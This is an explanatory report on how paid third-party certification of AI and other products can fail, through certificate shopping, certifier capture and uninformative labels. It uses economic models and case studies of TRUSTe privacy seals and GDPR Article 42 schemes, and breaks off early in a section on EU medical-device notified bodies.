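# Paid certification of AI: certificate shopping, certifier capture and real assurance

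## How a certification market works and how it can fail

In certification, an independent organization checks a company, product or process against a written standard and publicly attests that it conforms. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, date an early American example to 1894, when fire insurers founded the forerunner of Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical devices for a fee. Companies now also buy certificates and audit reports for artificial intelligence (AI), to show customers and regulators that they manage it well or that it complies with the law. The company being examined usually chooses the examiner and pays the bill. Depending on the conditions, this arrangement can give outsiders real assurance, reward lenient examiners, or produce labels used mainly for marketing.

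### What a certificate is for

When a hospital buys software to flag tumours on scans, the vendor has at least some idea of how often the software misses one. The hospital could find out only by running it on many scans with known outcomes, which few hospitals will do before every purchase. Dranove and Jin point out that brands, past experience and warranties fall short as substitutes for such testing. A patient who does badly after surgery often cannot tell whether the staff were at fault, many important purchases are too rare for anyone to learn from them, and warranties tend to cover complete breakdown rather than mediocre performance. A certifier (the organization that checks the product and issues the certificate, formally a "certification body") can afford expertise that a single buyer cannot, and one examination serves every buyer.

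Without certification, makers of good products lose money because buyers cannot tell their products from bad ones. Suppose the prices that fully informed buyers would pay are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Buyers who cannot tell the products apart will pay the average, 50, for any of them. The maker of a product worth 90 therefore loses 40 and would gladly pay for proof of its quality.

Economic theory predicts that if proving quality were free, almost every seller would do it. The maker of the best product proves its quality. Buyers then think less of the rest, so the maker of the next-best product has a reason to prove its quality too, and so on, until buyers take silence as a sign of the worst quality. Economists call this unraveling. It also requires buyers to notice silence and infer low quality from it. In many real markets, disclosure stays incomplete, as Dranove and Jin document.

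### Who does what, and who pays whom

Conformity assessment is any procedure that shows that something meets stated requirements. *AI Certification*, by Kuch and Kirmes of Germany's national accreditation body, distinguishes three kinds of assessor. In a first-party assessment, or self-assessment, the provider checks its own product and declares the result. In a second-party assessment, an organization with an interest in the product as a user checks it. In a third-party assessment, an independent body checks it, and international standards use the word "certification" only for this kind. A self-assessment may be accurate, but outsiders have little reason to believe it beyond the provider's word and any legal penalty for a false declaration.

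Third-party certification involves a chain of organizations. One body sometimes fills two of these roles, and funding varies by country, but the usual pattern is this:

| Party | What it does | Where its money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Standard writer, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) | Writes the requirements | Sales of standards and members' dues; industry experts contribute their time |
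| Scheme owner | Writes the criteria and rules under which certifiers work | Often licence fees from certifiers or clients |
| Certifier | Examines the client and issues or refuses the certificate | The client |
| Accreditation body | Approves certifiers as competent and impartial | Fees from certifiers, sometimes with public money |
| Client | Seeks the certificate | Its own customers and investors |
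| People who rely on the certificate | Buy, invest, regulate or simply live with the product | They pay no one in the chain directly |

The trouble starts with the last row. The accreditation service IAS, in its *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 4* (2016), a summary of the principles for certifiers of management systems, lists those who should be able to trust a certificate: the clients' customers, government authorities, non-governmental organizations, consumers and the public at large. None of them hires the certifier. The client does, and the summary states, "A client paying for certification is a threat to impartiality." Under the standard, clients still pay certifiers, who are expected to manage the threat.

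Accreditation bodies check certifiers, but they typically earn their fees from the certifiers they approve. The system is also incomplete for AI. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), written by a working group of academics, companies and auditors, found experienced certifiers and draft standards in place but weak demand and no settled view of what AI certificates should achieve. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the assessors who examine AI companies today are funded mainly by philanthropy and by those companies. The paper warns of "rubber stamping" where auditors compete for contracts that the audited companies award.

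Certificates also differ in what they cover. A product certificate states that a particular piece of software, tested or inspected in a particular way, meets certain requirements. A management-system certificate states that an organization has certain procedures in place, such as those for assessing risks and handling complaints. Certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, are of this second kind. A hospital that sees one on a vendor's website learns something about how the vendor is run, but gets no direct evidence of how many tumours the software misses.

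Kuch and Kirmes argue that management-system certificates are the only trust anchor available for complex AI models, because certifiers have no common standard for judging the models themselves. Nobody has yet agreed on how to measure bias in a dataset or on the threshold at which a model counts as robust. Their argument is a reason to want good management, but it does not make the certificate evidence of performance. A buyer who treats it as such will overrate the product, even if every party in the chain has been honest.

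### Shopping

Certificate shopping means approaching several certifiers or schemes and buying from the most lenient. A client that fails one examination can often go to another certifier without mentioning the first.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a substandard product has a probability q of passing any one certifier's examination, and the certifiers' errors are independent of each other. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − q)^n, so the client obtains at least one certificate with probability

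1 − (1 − q)^n.

With q = 0.1, a single attempt succeeds one time in ten. Ten attempts succeed with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

Certificate shopping can severely affect buyers. Suppose half of all products are substandard and every sound product passes on the first attempt. If each maker gets one attempt, about 9% of certified products are substandard. If the makers of substandard products try up to ten certifiers each, the share rises to 39%, even though no certifier has lowered its standard or taken a bribe. Dranove and Jin report the same conclusion from models of credit ratings, in which shopping and selective disclosure bias the published ratings even when each agency's own estimate is unbiased.

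Fees limit certificate shopping less than one might hope. If each attempt has a 10% chance of passing (q = 0.1), another attempt is worth the fee whenever the client values the certificate at more than ten times the fee. A failed attempt doesn't change this calculation, so a client who had reason to try once has the same reason to try again.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is doubtful. If all certifiers use the same checklist, a product that fails with one will probably fail with the next, and the chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is much lower than 65%. If certifiers differ in strictness and clients know which of them is lax, one attempt is enough. The formula also assumes that failed attempts stay secret, since a buyer who knew of nine refusals would give little weight to the tenth certifier's approval.

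The problem is acute among credit rating agencies, which grade the risk of bonds and similar investments, because a bond's issuer typically paid an agency only if the rating was published. An issuer could look at a proposed grade, decline it and go to another agency. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models this market with some investors who see through inflated ratings and others who take them at face value. It finds that two competing agencies often serve the market worse than one. A second rating could give investors more information, but it also gives the issuer another chance at a good grade to show to the trusting investors.

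Shopping also affects which companies want the label. Those with the most to hide gain the most from it, so a label that is easy to get may attract them disproportionately. Economists call this adverse selection, and one researcher has measured it among privacy seals.

### Capture

Certifier capture occurs when a certifier's judgment shifts in its clients' favor because its income or future work depends on them, and certifiers know that clients can leave. Bribery is the crude form, but the prospect of more business can also influence a certifier. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the false accounts of the energy company Enron, was allegedly induced by other lucrative business from Enron.

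In *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (2004, published in a journal in 2005), the economist Roland Strausz asked when a certifier's concern for its reputation is enough to prevent capture. The certifier weighs a gain today against the profits it will lose if buyers stop trusting it. The simplified version below reduces the fee, the cost of testing and the bribe to two quantities. It also makes detection uncertain, whereas in the original buyers always discover a product's true quality after using it.

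Let the certifier earn a profit π in every period as long as buyers trust it. Let d be its discount factor, the value today of one unit of profit next period, so that d = 0.9 means that 100 next year is worth 90 now. Let p be the probability that a false pass comes to light and ruins the certifier, and b the gain from granting one. A certifier that loses its business from next period onward loses

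dπ + d²π + d³π + … = dπ/(1 − d).

It loses this only with probability p, so it stays honest only if

b < p·d·π/(1 − d).

With π = 100 and d = 0.9, the future business is worth 900 today. If p = 0.05, the limit on b is 45, and a client able to offer more than that can buy a pass. If a competitor takes half the business, π falls to 50 and the limit falls to 22.5, because the certifier has less to lose, even though it is no greedier and detection is no less likely.

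In Strausz's full model, which derives the fee and the bribe instead of assuming them, honest certification again needs fees well above cost, because a certifier that earns nothing from honesty has nothing to lose by taking a bribe. The necessary fee may even exceed the one a monopolist would choose for profit alone. If testing is free and the certifier enjoys the full value of a bribe, then on the scale of 0 to 100 used above, the most profitable fee is 25, but honesty is easiest to sustain at about 29. At the higher fee, more good products go without a certificate, so buyers think better of uncertified products, and a maker of poor ones will pay less for a certificate. Strausz also found that one certifier with the whole market can stay honest at a lower fee than several that share it, and that price competition therefore tends toward monopoly.

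The simplified condition also implies that a large client can give a certifier a reason to be dishonest without offering a bribe. Suppose a client contributes x of the certifier's profit π each period and will leave for good if it fails certification. A certifier that honestly fails the client keeps π − x per period. One that dishonestly passes it keeps π, but loses everything if detected, which happens with probability p. Honesty is more profitable only if x is less than pπ, meaning that the client's share of the certifier's profit is smaller than the probability of detection. At p = 0.05, the certifier has a financial reason to pass any client that supplies more than a twentieth of its profit, even if that client should fail.

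Accreditation bodies recognize this risk. ACCREDIA (2019), the Italian accreditation body, singled out certifiers that work for a single client or depend on one important client in its guidance on impartiality. Bolton and colleagues cite evidence from finance that points the same way: rating agencies graded the products of large issuers more favourably. (Large issuers might also have had better products, though the ratings of such products generally did not hold up well in 2007 and 2008.)

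It is hard to say how common capture is. Strausz observed that few cases are documented and took this as a sign that certifiers generally resist capture, but a low p would also produce few documented cases.

### Labels that reveal little

A certifier can be honest, face no competitor and still sell a certificate that gives buyers almost no information. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies a monopoly certifier that can choose how much to reveal. In a range of settings, its most profitable policy is to disclose only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, and it can capture a large share of the gains from trade by doing so.

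The mechanism depends on buyers assuming the worst when a maker discloses nothing, which is also what drives unraveling. In the earlier example, products are worth between 0 and 100 and their makers know their quality. Suppose a certifier charges 49 for a label that shows only that the maker bought it. If buyers assume that a product without the label is worthless, its maker earns nothing. A product with the label sells for the average, 50, which leaves its maker 1, so every maker buys the label. Buyers learn nothing and pay the same price as before, but the certifier collects 49 of every 50 they pay.

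The certifier would earn much less if it reported each product's exact value. Only makers of better products would buy the certificate, since a maker has no use for proof that its product is worth 10, whereas a vague certificate keeps makers of mediocre products paying too. In Strausz's setting, with free testing, the best fee for exact reports is 25, and half of the makers pay it. The certifier therefore earns an average of 12.5 for each product on the market, compared with 49 for the empty label.

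This outcome is extreme and depends on what buyers believe. If they ignored a missing label and kept paying 50 for unlabelled products, no maker would pay 49 for a label. Dranove and Jin note that a certifier that could charge according to the certification result might do as well with full disclosure. But Celik and Strausz (2026), in *Informative Certification*, find the same extraction in a different model, where even the seller is unsure of its product's quality. They describe certification of this kind as pure extraction that creates no value.

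The seller's own ignorance matters for AI because a developer may not know how its system will behave in use. Celik and Strausz distinguish "soft" information, which the seller already has and reveals by which certificate it chooses, from "hard" information, which comes from new tests. In their model, a monopoly certifier draws out all of the soft information but limits the hard information it produces. If it sold an informative test cheaply to weaker sellers, stronger sellers would want it too, because they expect to do well on it, and the certifier would have to give up some income to keep them on more expensive contracts. In their worked example, the certifier does no informative testing. If this result carries over to AI, a market for paid certification would be slowest to supply the test results that neither the developer nor the buyer already has.

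In *How to Sell Hard Information*, Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues (2020) model a market where sellers decide privately whether to take a test and whether to show the score. Buyers then suspect any seller without a score of hiding a bad one, and the tester can profit from that suspicion even though its information has no social value. The researchers conclude that a large and profitable certification industry is not in itself evidence that certificates help anyone in the market.

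Pass/fail labels are a mild form of the same thing. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, found that pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide, and that a higher standard would serve the public better. But Pollrich and Wagner, in *Informational Opacity and Honest Certification*, argue that less precise certificates reduce the threat of capture because they limit the bribes a client would find worth paying. Requiring finer grades could therefore make each grade more tempting to buy.

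Competition among certifiers can reduce or worsen these failures. In Lizzeri's model it can lead certifiers to reveal everything, but in Strausz's it weakens honesty, and in Bolton and colleagues' it makes shopping easier. The models disagree largely because, as Bolton and colleagues point out, Lizzeri assumes that a certifier commits to a disclosure rule and keeps to it, whereas a rating agency can distort its findings. Adding certifiers therefore remedies uninformative labels only where something else already keeps certifiers truthful.

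### When reputation keeps certifiers honest

Certifiers can reasonably argue that reputation keeps them honest, because a certifier known for false passes loses the trust it sells. Cole and Cooley (2014), in *Rating Agencies*, reject the common view that credit ratings became unreliable because issuers paid for them, and present a model in which reputation keeps ratings sound. The auditor Andersen lost its public credibility after Enron and went bankrupt, which is the punishment the theory depends on. For AI, Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, expect public audits and certificates to push companies toward better practice, although they do not claim that market forces alone can protect society.

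Who pays the certifier may also matter less than it seems. In *Certification and Market Transparency*, Stahl and Strausz (2017) argue that a market can reveal more about quality when sellers pay than when buyers do, because sellers use certificates to signal it.

The reply is sound as far as its conditions hold, which follow from the honesty condition. Failures have to be visible and people have to trace them to the certifier; p depends on both. If one false pass in four leads to a failure that anyone notices, and people connect one in five of those failures with the certifier, p is 0.05. Failures also have to come soon enough to matter. If exposure takes ten periods longer than in the example above, the certifier keeps its profits in the meantime, and the limit on b drops from 45 to about 16.

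A certified boiler that explodes in its first winter meets all these conditions, but a hiring system that rejects qualified applicants may meet none of them. The applicants seldom learn why they were rejected, and a certificate for the vendor's management system does not cover how well the software chooses. A certifier new to a field also has no track record there to lose, and nearly every AI certifier is new.

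Even when people do find out, reputation can fail to keep certifiers honest. *Rating the Raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) examines the rating agencies' defence that cheating would put their reputation at too much risk. In the paper's model, this defence holds only when a large part of an agency's income comes from rating simple products, where its reputation is not at stake. Otherwise, an agency may build trust with accurate ratings and later exploit it by issuing inflated ones. Certifiers also have a reputation among their clients. Dranove and Jin give the example of vehicle emissions inspectors, who attract more customers if they are known for easy passes.

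### Questions to ask of any certification market

The models leave a good deal open, including how large p and b are in practice, which only evidence from actual markets can settle. They do indicate where to look:

- Who chooses the certifier? A client with a free choice can shop, and certifiers that know this may go easy on it before it ever threatens to leave. Experiments with pollution inspectors have tested what happens when someone else chooses.
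- Who pays, and how much of the certifier's income comes from that payer or from other work for it?
- Who checks the checker? An accreditation body that reads a certifier's paperwork raises p much less than one that repeats inspections without warning. Dranove and Jin add the awkward question of who certifies the certifier of certifiers.
- Who sees failures, how soon, and can they tell which certifier passed the product?
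- Who bears the loss? If it falls on patients or job applicants, who sign no contract with the certifier, neither the client nor the certifier has much reason of its own to prefer a strict examination.

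## Privacy seals: TRUSTe and GDPR Article 42

A privacy seal is a certificate about how a company handles personal data, usually displayed as a logo on its website. Someone who types an email address into a form cannot see what the site does with it. TRUSTe, which began as a non-profit in 1997, sold the best-known seal in the United States. The European Union later wrote privacy certification into law. Companies choose and pay their certifier under both systems, but in Europe public authorities approve the criteria and the certifiers.

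### What TRUSTe checked

Sites paid TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year and put its seal on their registration and checkout pages. Benjamin Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, found that TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own accounts of their practices. Members had to disclose what information they collected and accept complaints through TRUSTe. In the early days, a site needed only a privacy policy, whatever it contained.

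TRUSTe rarely acted against its members and revoked two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onward and concluded that none required a member to change anything. In 2004 it investigated Gratis Internet and cleared it. New York's attorney general later went to court and showed that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, despite promising in its privacy policy not to.

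In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, endorsed private seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy.

### Edelman's test

Edelman asked whether a visitor should trust a site more on seeing the seal. By Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to revise a probability in light of evidence, the answer is yes only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy),

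meaning that trustworthy sites are more likely to hold the seal than untrustworthy ones. Under strong enough adverse selection, the inequality reverses and the seal becomes a reason for caution.

Edelman identified untrustworthy sites using data from SiteAdvisor, whose software tested websites automatically. The software entered a different email address in every form it found and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered, each on its own virtual computer, and scanned for spyware. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, compared the results for about half a million of the most visited sites with the membership lists of TRUSTe and a stricter competitor, BBBOnLine.

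| Group of sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. About 38 of every 10,000 untrustworthy sites held the seal, compared with 17 of every 10,000 trustworthy ones. Nearly 95% of TRUSTe's members still passed SiteAdvisor's tests, so the seal was only weak evidence that a site was untrustworthy.

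Edelman repeated the analysis using only sites that offered downloads or asked for email addresses. This excluded pages with no forms or downloads, which could have produced the result because they have few ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests and little reason to want a privacy certificate. The association was smaller but still statistically significant. It also held after controlling for traffic and the type of web address.

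TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was a useful monitoring tool but no authority on privacy. This objection has some force, because TRUSTe had no rule against sending large numbers of emails or bundling advertising software with downloads, so a site could fail SiteAdvisor's tests while keeping every promise it had made to TRUSTe. Edelman answered that ordinary users took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. His data therefore show that TRUSTe's rules left out much of what visitors cared about, but not that TRUSTe misapplied them. TRUSTe also disputed some of his examples, saying that two of the companies he named had left the program and that a database error had put a third on its customer list. But it conceded that as an accreditation program it would "err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy."

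Edelman also used archived membership lists to see how the seal had changed. In January 1998 TRUSTe had 28 certified sites, none of them untrustworthy. Untrustworthy sites made up 1.8% of 1,467 members in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. The last figure is below the 5.4% in the table, presumably because the table covers only heavily visited sites. He judged past members by their present behavior, so the trend is rougher than the main comparison. Still, it fits his explanation of how a poor seal survives, in which respectable early members give the seal a good reputation, users are slow to revise their opinion, and less respectable companies then pay to benefit from that reputation.

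### The stricter seal

BBBOnLine belonged to the Better Business Bureau, a network of local business associations. An applicant had to join its local bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and meet about three dozen rules on its privacy policy and practices. Of the 287 sites in the sample that BBBOnLine had certified, 3 were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the rate among uncertified sites.

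That difference is suggestive, but the numbers are too small for it to be statistically significant. Among sites with forms or downloads, the estimated association becomes negative, though it is also not significant. Edelman's evidence against the TRUSTe seal is much stronger than his evidence for this one.

BBBOnLine's stricter privacy seal cost no more than TRUSTe's but attracted far fewer clients. Datamation's *How Trustworthy Is the TRUSTe Logo* put the BBBOnLine price at $225 to $5,000 a year, and Edelman gave a maximum of $7,000. BBBOnLine reported 631 certificates in total and had a backlog of applications, which Edelman attributed partly to the extra checks. By the time his paper appeared, BBBOnLine had closed the privacy program to new applicants. A company that wanted a logo quickly had little reason to wait for the stricter one, since many visitors would not have known the difference.

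### The missed rechecks

In November 2014 the FTC announced that TRUSTe had agreed to settle charges of deceiving consumers. TRUSTe had told the public that it rechecked every certified company each year. According to the complaint, it failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. After becoming a for-profit company in 2008, TRUSTe continued to recertify sites whose privacy policies called it a non-profit, in wording that TRUSTe had once supplied.

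The settlement cost TRUSTe $200,000 (FTC, 2015). That is less than $200 for each missed recheck, on a seal for which some clients paid thousands of dollars a year. The final order also prohibited further misstatements about its certification process, with penalties of up to $16,000 for each violation, which gave TRUSTe a stronger reason to be truthful than it had before.

Under the honesty condition in the previous section, the penalty was small and came late. The FTC filed its complaint about eight years after the first missed rechecks. Its legal basis was also narrow, because it pursued TRUSTe for false statements about its process and did not have to show that any certified site had mistreated its users. The FTC would have had no such case against a seal program that promised no rechecks, even if that program offered consumers less.

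### Public authorities enter the market

Articles 42 and 43 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, provide for certification. Certificates are open both to controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, and to processors, such as cloud hosts, which handle data on a controller's behalf. As Europrivacy, one of the certification schemes, explains to prospective clients, a certificate covers particular processing activities, such as running a customer database, rather than a whole company.

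A scheme owner first writes criteria and submits them to a national data protection authority. If the scheme is for one country, that authority approves the criteria after an opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which the national authorities sit. If the owner wants a European Data Protection Seal, valid in every member state, the EDPB decides whether to approve the criteria.

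Under Article 43, certifiers must themselves obtain accreditation from the data protection authority, the national accreditation body or both. Luxembourg's authority, the CNPD, audits each applicant before approving it and again every year. Each approval lasts five years and covers only one scheme. The certifier pays the CNPD a fee.

Once a certifier is approved, the market works much as it did for TRUSTe. The client picks a certifier, pays it and gives it access to the relevant processing. The certificate lasts up to three years and can be renewed. Either the certifier or the authority can withdraw it if the client stops meeting the criteria, whereas no public body could withdraw a TRUSTe seal.

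The EDPB's *Opinion 14/2026 on the Europrivacy certification criteria* (2026) explicitly excludes approval of the methods certifiers use to evaluate clients. The board may ask for general information about those methods, but only to judge whether the criteria can be audited. Two certifiers can therefore do different amounts of testing under the same approved criteria, and the accrediting authority is responsible for noticing the difference.

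### What a client gains

Certification does not change a company's legal duties. If a certified company breaks the law, it is fully responsible, and the authorities keep all their powers to investigate and punish it. Otherwise, a company could pay a certifier of its choice for immunity.

The certificate may, however, affect a fine. Article 83 lists adherence to an approved certification mechanism among the factors that an authority must consider when deciding whether to impose a fine and how large it should be. The CNPD's *GDPR Certification*, a brochure for companies, says that a certificate can count as proof of good faith and make a sanction less severe if the company can demonstrate the measures it has actually taken. The brochure adds that a certificate does not rule out a sanction.

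A reward of this kind is worth little to most companies. If a company expects a 1% chance each year of a €500,000 fine and thinks a certificate would reduce the fine by a fifth, the certificate saves it an expected 0.01 × 0.2 × €500,000, or €1,000 a year. Companies with riskier processing would save more, which brings back a mild form of adverse selection because the reward appeals most to those that expect to be fined.

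Commercial benefits may matter more. A controller must choose processors that offer sufficient guarantees of data protection, and a certificate helps a processor demonstrate them. When the consultancy PwC Luxembourg obtained a certificate in 2024, one of its executives said the certificate would sustain the trust clients required (PwC Luxembourg, *A Europe First*, 2024).

### Three schemes

Schemes under Article 42 differ in who owns them and how far along they are. GDPR-CARPA belongs to a regulator, Europrivacy to a center that grew out of a European research program, and the Lexing scheme to a French company.

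| | GDPR-CARPA | Europrivacy | Lexing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | CNPD, the Luxembourg authority | European Centre for Certification and Privacy | Lexing |
| Approval | National, May 2022 | European seal, October 2022; new version April 2026 | National, July 2025 |
| Certifiers | Audit firms with CNPD approval, including EY PFS Solutions and Grant Thornton | Certifiers with accreditation in any member state | None as of 14 January 2026 |
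| Who can apply | Controllers and processors established in Luxembourg | Controllers and processors in Europe and, since April 2026, others subject to the GDPR | Controllers in France, and those elsewhere in the EU whose services target or affect people in France |
| Price | Set by the certifier | Set by the certifier | No certifier to set one |

GDPR-CARPA has the most demanding audit of any privacy seal whose owner has publicly described one, and TRUSTe's members faced nothing comparable. According to the CNPD's *The certification scheme "GDPR CARPA"*, the certifier must follow ISAE 3000, an international standard for auditors' assurance work, and produce a "Type 2" report. The auditor first examines whether a client's procedures would satisfy the criteria on paper, then tests, by sampling and interviews, whether they have worked in practice over a period. The auditor takes formal responsibility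 for the opinion, and the client must pass a full audit every year to keep its certificate.

The scheme also excludes services aimed at children under 16 and processing for which two companies are jointly responsible. It covers how the client governs security but does not certify that data are secure. The CNPD advises anyone who wants assurance about the security measures themselves to look at other certificates.

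Europrivacy has a wider reach. A company can submit processing that it shares with another controller, but the certifier must then establish that the applicant is fully responsible for meeting the relevant obligations. Certificates are valid across the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

A full yearly audit under GDPR-CARPA is unlikely to be cheap, but prices are hard to compare because certifiers set them case by case. The CNPD says that it plays no part in setting prices and that they depend on the complexity of the processing, the size of the organization and the scope of the scheme.

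### Europrivacy goes abroad

On 15 April 2026 the EDPB adopted two opinions on Europrivacy. They are easy to confuse, partly because the scheme owner's announcement, *Major Change in International Data Transfers* (Europrivacy, 2026), covers both under one headline.

Opinion 14/2026 opened the ordinary seal to companies outside the EEA that are subject to the GDPR because they offer goods or services to people in the EEA or monitor their behavior there. For example, an American company that sells a fitness app in Germany can now obtain a certificate for its processing, but the certificate does not authorize anyone to send personal data to the United States.

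Opinion 15/2026 concerns separate criteria for companies outside the EEA that are not directly subject to the GDPR but receive data from someone who is. A payroll firm in India that works for a French employer might qualify. The GDPR restricts transfers to countries whose data protection the EU has not recognized as adequate. A certificate under these criteria, together with binding commitments by the recipient, can provide the safeguard such a transfer needs. These are the first certification criteria the EDPB has approved for this purpose, according to the law firm Pearl Cohen's *EDPB approves first European data protection seals for GDPR compliance*.

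Both routes depend on the law of the applicant's country, because a company might be unable to keep its promises if the government could seize the data without proper limits. Under the ordinary seal, an applicant from a country without EU recognition must provide a legal expert's report that national law does not prevent compliance, and the certifier must end the application if the applicant cannot show this. The transfer certificate has a similar requirement, and InfoLawGroup's *Europe Just Activated a New Tool for Cross-Border Data Transfers* notes that the recipient commissions the assessment. The client therefore chooses this examiner as well as the certifier, and an unfavorable finding would end the process.

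### How many certificates exist

Public registers do not give the total number of certificates issued. The GDPR requires the EDPB to keep a register of schemes, but not of the certificates issued under them. On 1 September 2026 the EDPB's *Certification Mechanisms and Data Protection Seals and Marks* had 17 entries, including some rules for accrediting certifiers and some older versions of the same scheme. The listed criteria come from at least ten owners, three of which have a European seal: Europrivacy, EuroPriSe and the Dutch company Brand Compliance.

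A Europrivacy certificate becomes valid only when it is published in the scheme's official registry. But the registry returns results only for search terms of at least three characters, so a visitor can check a company by name but cannot see the whole list. In Europrivacy's *Happy New Year 2026* (2026), the scheme owner wrote that it had delivered "many more" certifications during 2025 but gave no figure. Edelman could test TRUSTe's seal because its membership list was public, and the same test of Europrivacy is much harder because its registry can only be searched.

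GDPR certification started slowly. The CNPD approved the first GDPR certifier in Europe, EY PFS Solutions, on 12 October 2022, according to the CNPD's *Certification in the field of data protection* (2022). The GDPR had by then applied for more than four years. PwC Luxembourg presented its Europrivacy certificate as a European first in June 2024, twenty months after the EDPB had approved the criteria.

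### Why the start was slow

Slow approval accounts for much of the delay up to 2022. The CNPD began public consultation on GDPR-CARPA in June 2018 but did not adopt the criteria until May 2022, and nobody could buy a certificate in the meantime.

Approval has since become faster. Lexing applied to the French authority, CNIL, for approval of its certification criteria on 20 January 2025, and CNIL's *Deliberation 2025 064 du 10 juillet 2025* (2025) granted it less than six months later. The EDPB's *Certification* page lists eight opinions on certification criteria between December 2024 and April 2026. But six months after Lexing's approval, companies still could not apply for certification because no certifier had accreditation, according to CNIL's *List of approved certification mechanisms* (2026). This could be another administrative delay, or certifiers may have expected too few clients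 to justify the expense of accreditation. In the second case, weak demand would have caused the delay rather than resulted from it.

Demand is weak partly because a company can comply with the GDPR without a certificate, and a possible reduction in a fine is a poor return on the cost of an audit. InfoLawGroup expects most organizations to keep using standard contractual clauses, ready-made contract terms for data transfers, because these have no upfront cost. It sees a market for the transfer certificate among companies whose partners insist on it, and among those that receive large amounts of data from many European partners, since one audit could serve all of those partners.

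ISO certificates may also take some of the demand. ISO/IEC 27001 covers an organization's management of information security, and ISO/IEC 27701 covers its management of privacy. Both can apply to a whole organization and are familiar to customers outside Europe. Europrivacy's *Data Protection Certification Legally Recognized by the GDPR* compares the Europrivacy certificate with ISO/IEC 27001 and claims legal effects under the GDPR as an advantage, so Europrivacy's owner evidently regards ISO/IEC 27001 as a competitor. The advantage is real, but it may not justify another audit for a client that mainly wants to reassure customers. Without sales figures, nobody can say how many clients Europrivacy loses this way.

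Weak legal reward seems the best explanation for low uptake since 2022, although the evidence is thin. Slow approval cannot explain why a company that could have bought a Europrivacy certificate in 2024 did not. The transfer certificate offers a partial test because it gives the client a legal basis for receiving data, while the ordinary seal offers only a chance of leniency. If the transfer certificate sells well and the ordinary seal does not, at similar prices, weak legal reward was probably the problem.

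### Whether public approval prevents shopping

Public approval of criteria rules out one kind of certificate shopping. A scheme owner cannot lawfully sell a GDPR certificate that requires only a privacy policy, as TRUSTe's seal once did. The criteria must reflect the GDPR's actual obligations, and the EDPB examines them before any client sees them.

Clients can still choose among schemes that meet that minimum. A company in Luxembourg can apply for GDPR-CARPA, with its full yearly audit, or for Europrivacy. If it acts as a processor, it could also consider EuroPriSe or Brand Compliance. Some companies will choose by scope, for instance because GDPR-CARPA excludes their type of processing. Others may choose the audit they expect to be easiest. The EDPB's approval doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't cover evaluation methods.

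Clients can also choose a certifier from another country, because any certifier accredited in one member state can issue a European seal that is valid in all of them. PwC Luxembourg received its certificate from TAM CERT, a Hungarian company. Nothing suggests that TAM CERT was lenient, and there may have been few certifiers to choose from. But a client that can choose a certifier abroad can also choose which country's authority supervises that certifier, and some authorities may be stricter than others.

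Article 43 requires a certifier to notify the authority before issuing a certificate, so that the authority can block it, and to give the authority reasons for granting or withdrawing one. The article does not require a certifier to report refusing a client, so the next certifier may not know about earlier failed attempts.

By the shopping formula from the previous section, if supervision cut a substandard client's chance of passing any one examination from 10% to 3%, a client with ten certifiers to try would still succeed 26% of the time, down from 65%, assuming the certifiers' errors are independent. With only two certifiers, the client's chance under the same supervision would be about 6%. The small number of certifiers may therefore be limiting shopping as much as public supervision does. If the market grows as the EDPB and the scheme owners hope, that limit will weaken, and more will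 depend on how closely national authorities check the certifiers' work.

The authorities also have some stake in the market. The CNPD owns GDPR-CARPA, approves its certifiers and enforces the GDPR against their clients. It is well placed to discover a false pass, because investigating a certified company would also expose the certifier's mistakes, but it has an interest in its scheme's success. One of its commissioners, Alain Herrmann, attended the event where PwC Luxembourg received its certificate and contributed a statement to Europrivacy's announcement in 2026. He said certification could play a key role in international data flows if it came with "strong safeguards and effective oversight," and the CNPD is one of the institutions that would have to provide that oversight.

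## Medical-device notified bodies and the PIP breast implants

Privacy certificates are optional in Europe, but a manufacturer cannot lawfully sell a pacemaker or a hip implant there without a certificate. National governments decide which certifiers may issue these certificates, but the manufacturer chooses among them and pays the fee. For years a French company, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), held such a certificate while it filled breast implants with industrial silicone.

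### How a device gets its CE mark

A manufacturer puts the CE mark on a product to declare that it meets EU law. The law sorts medical devices into four risk classes. The maker of a sticking plaster can usually apply the mark itself, but the maker of a riskier device first needs a certificate from a notified body, a certifier that an EU member state has designated to assess particular types of device. Notified bodies are usually private companies.

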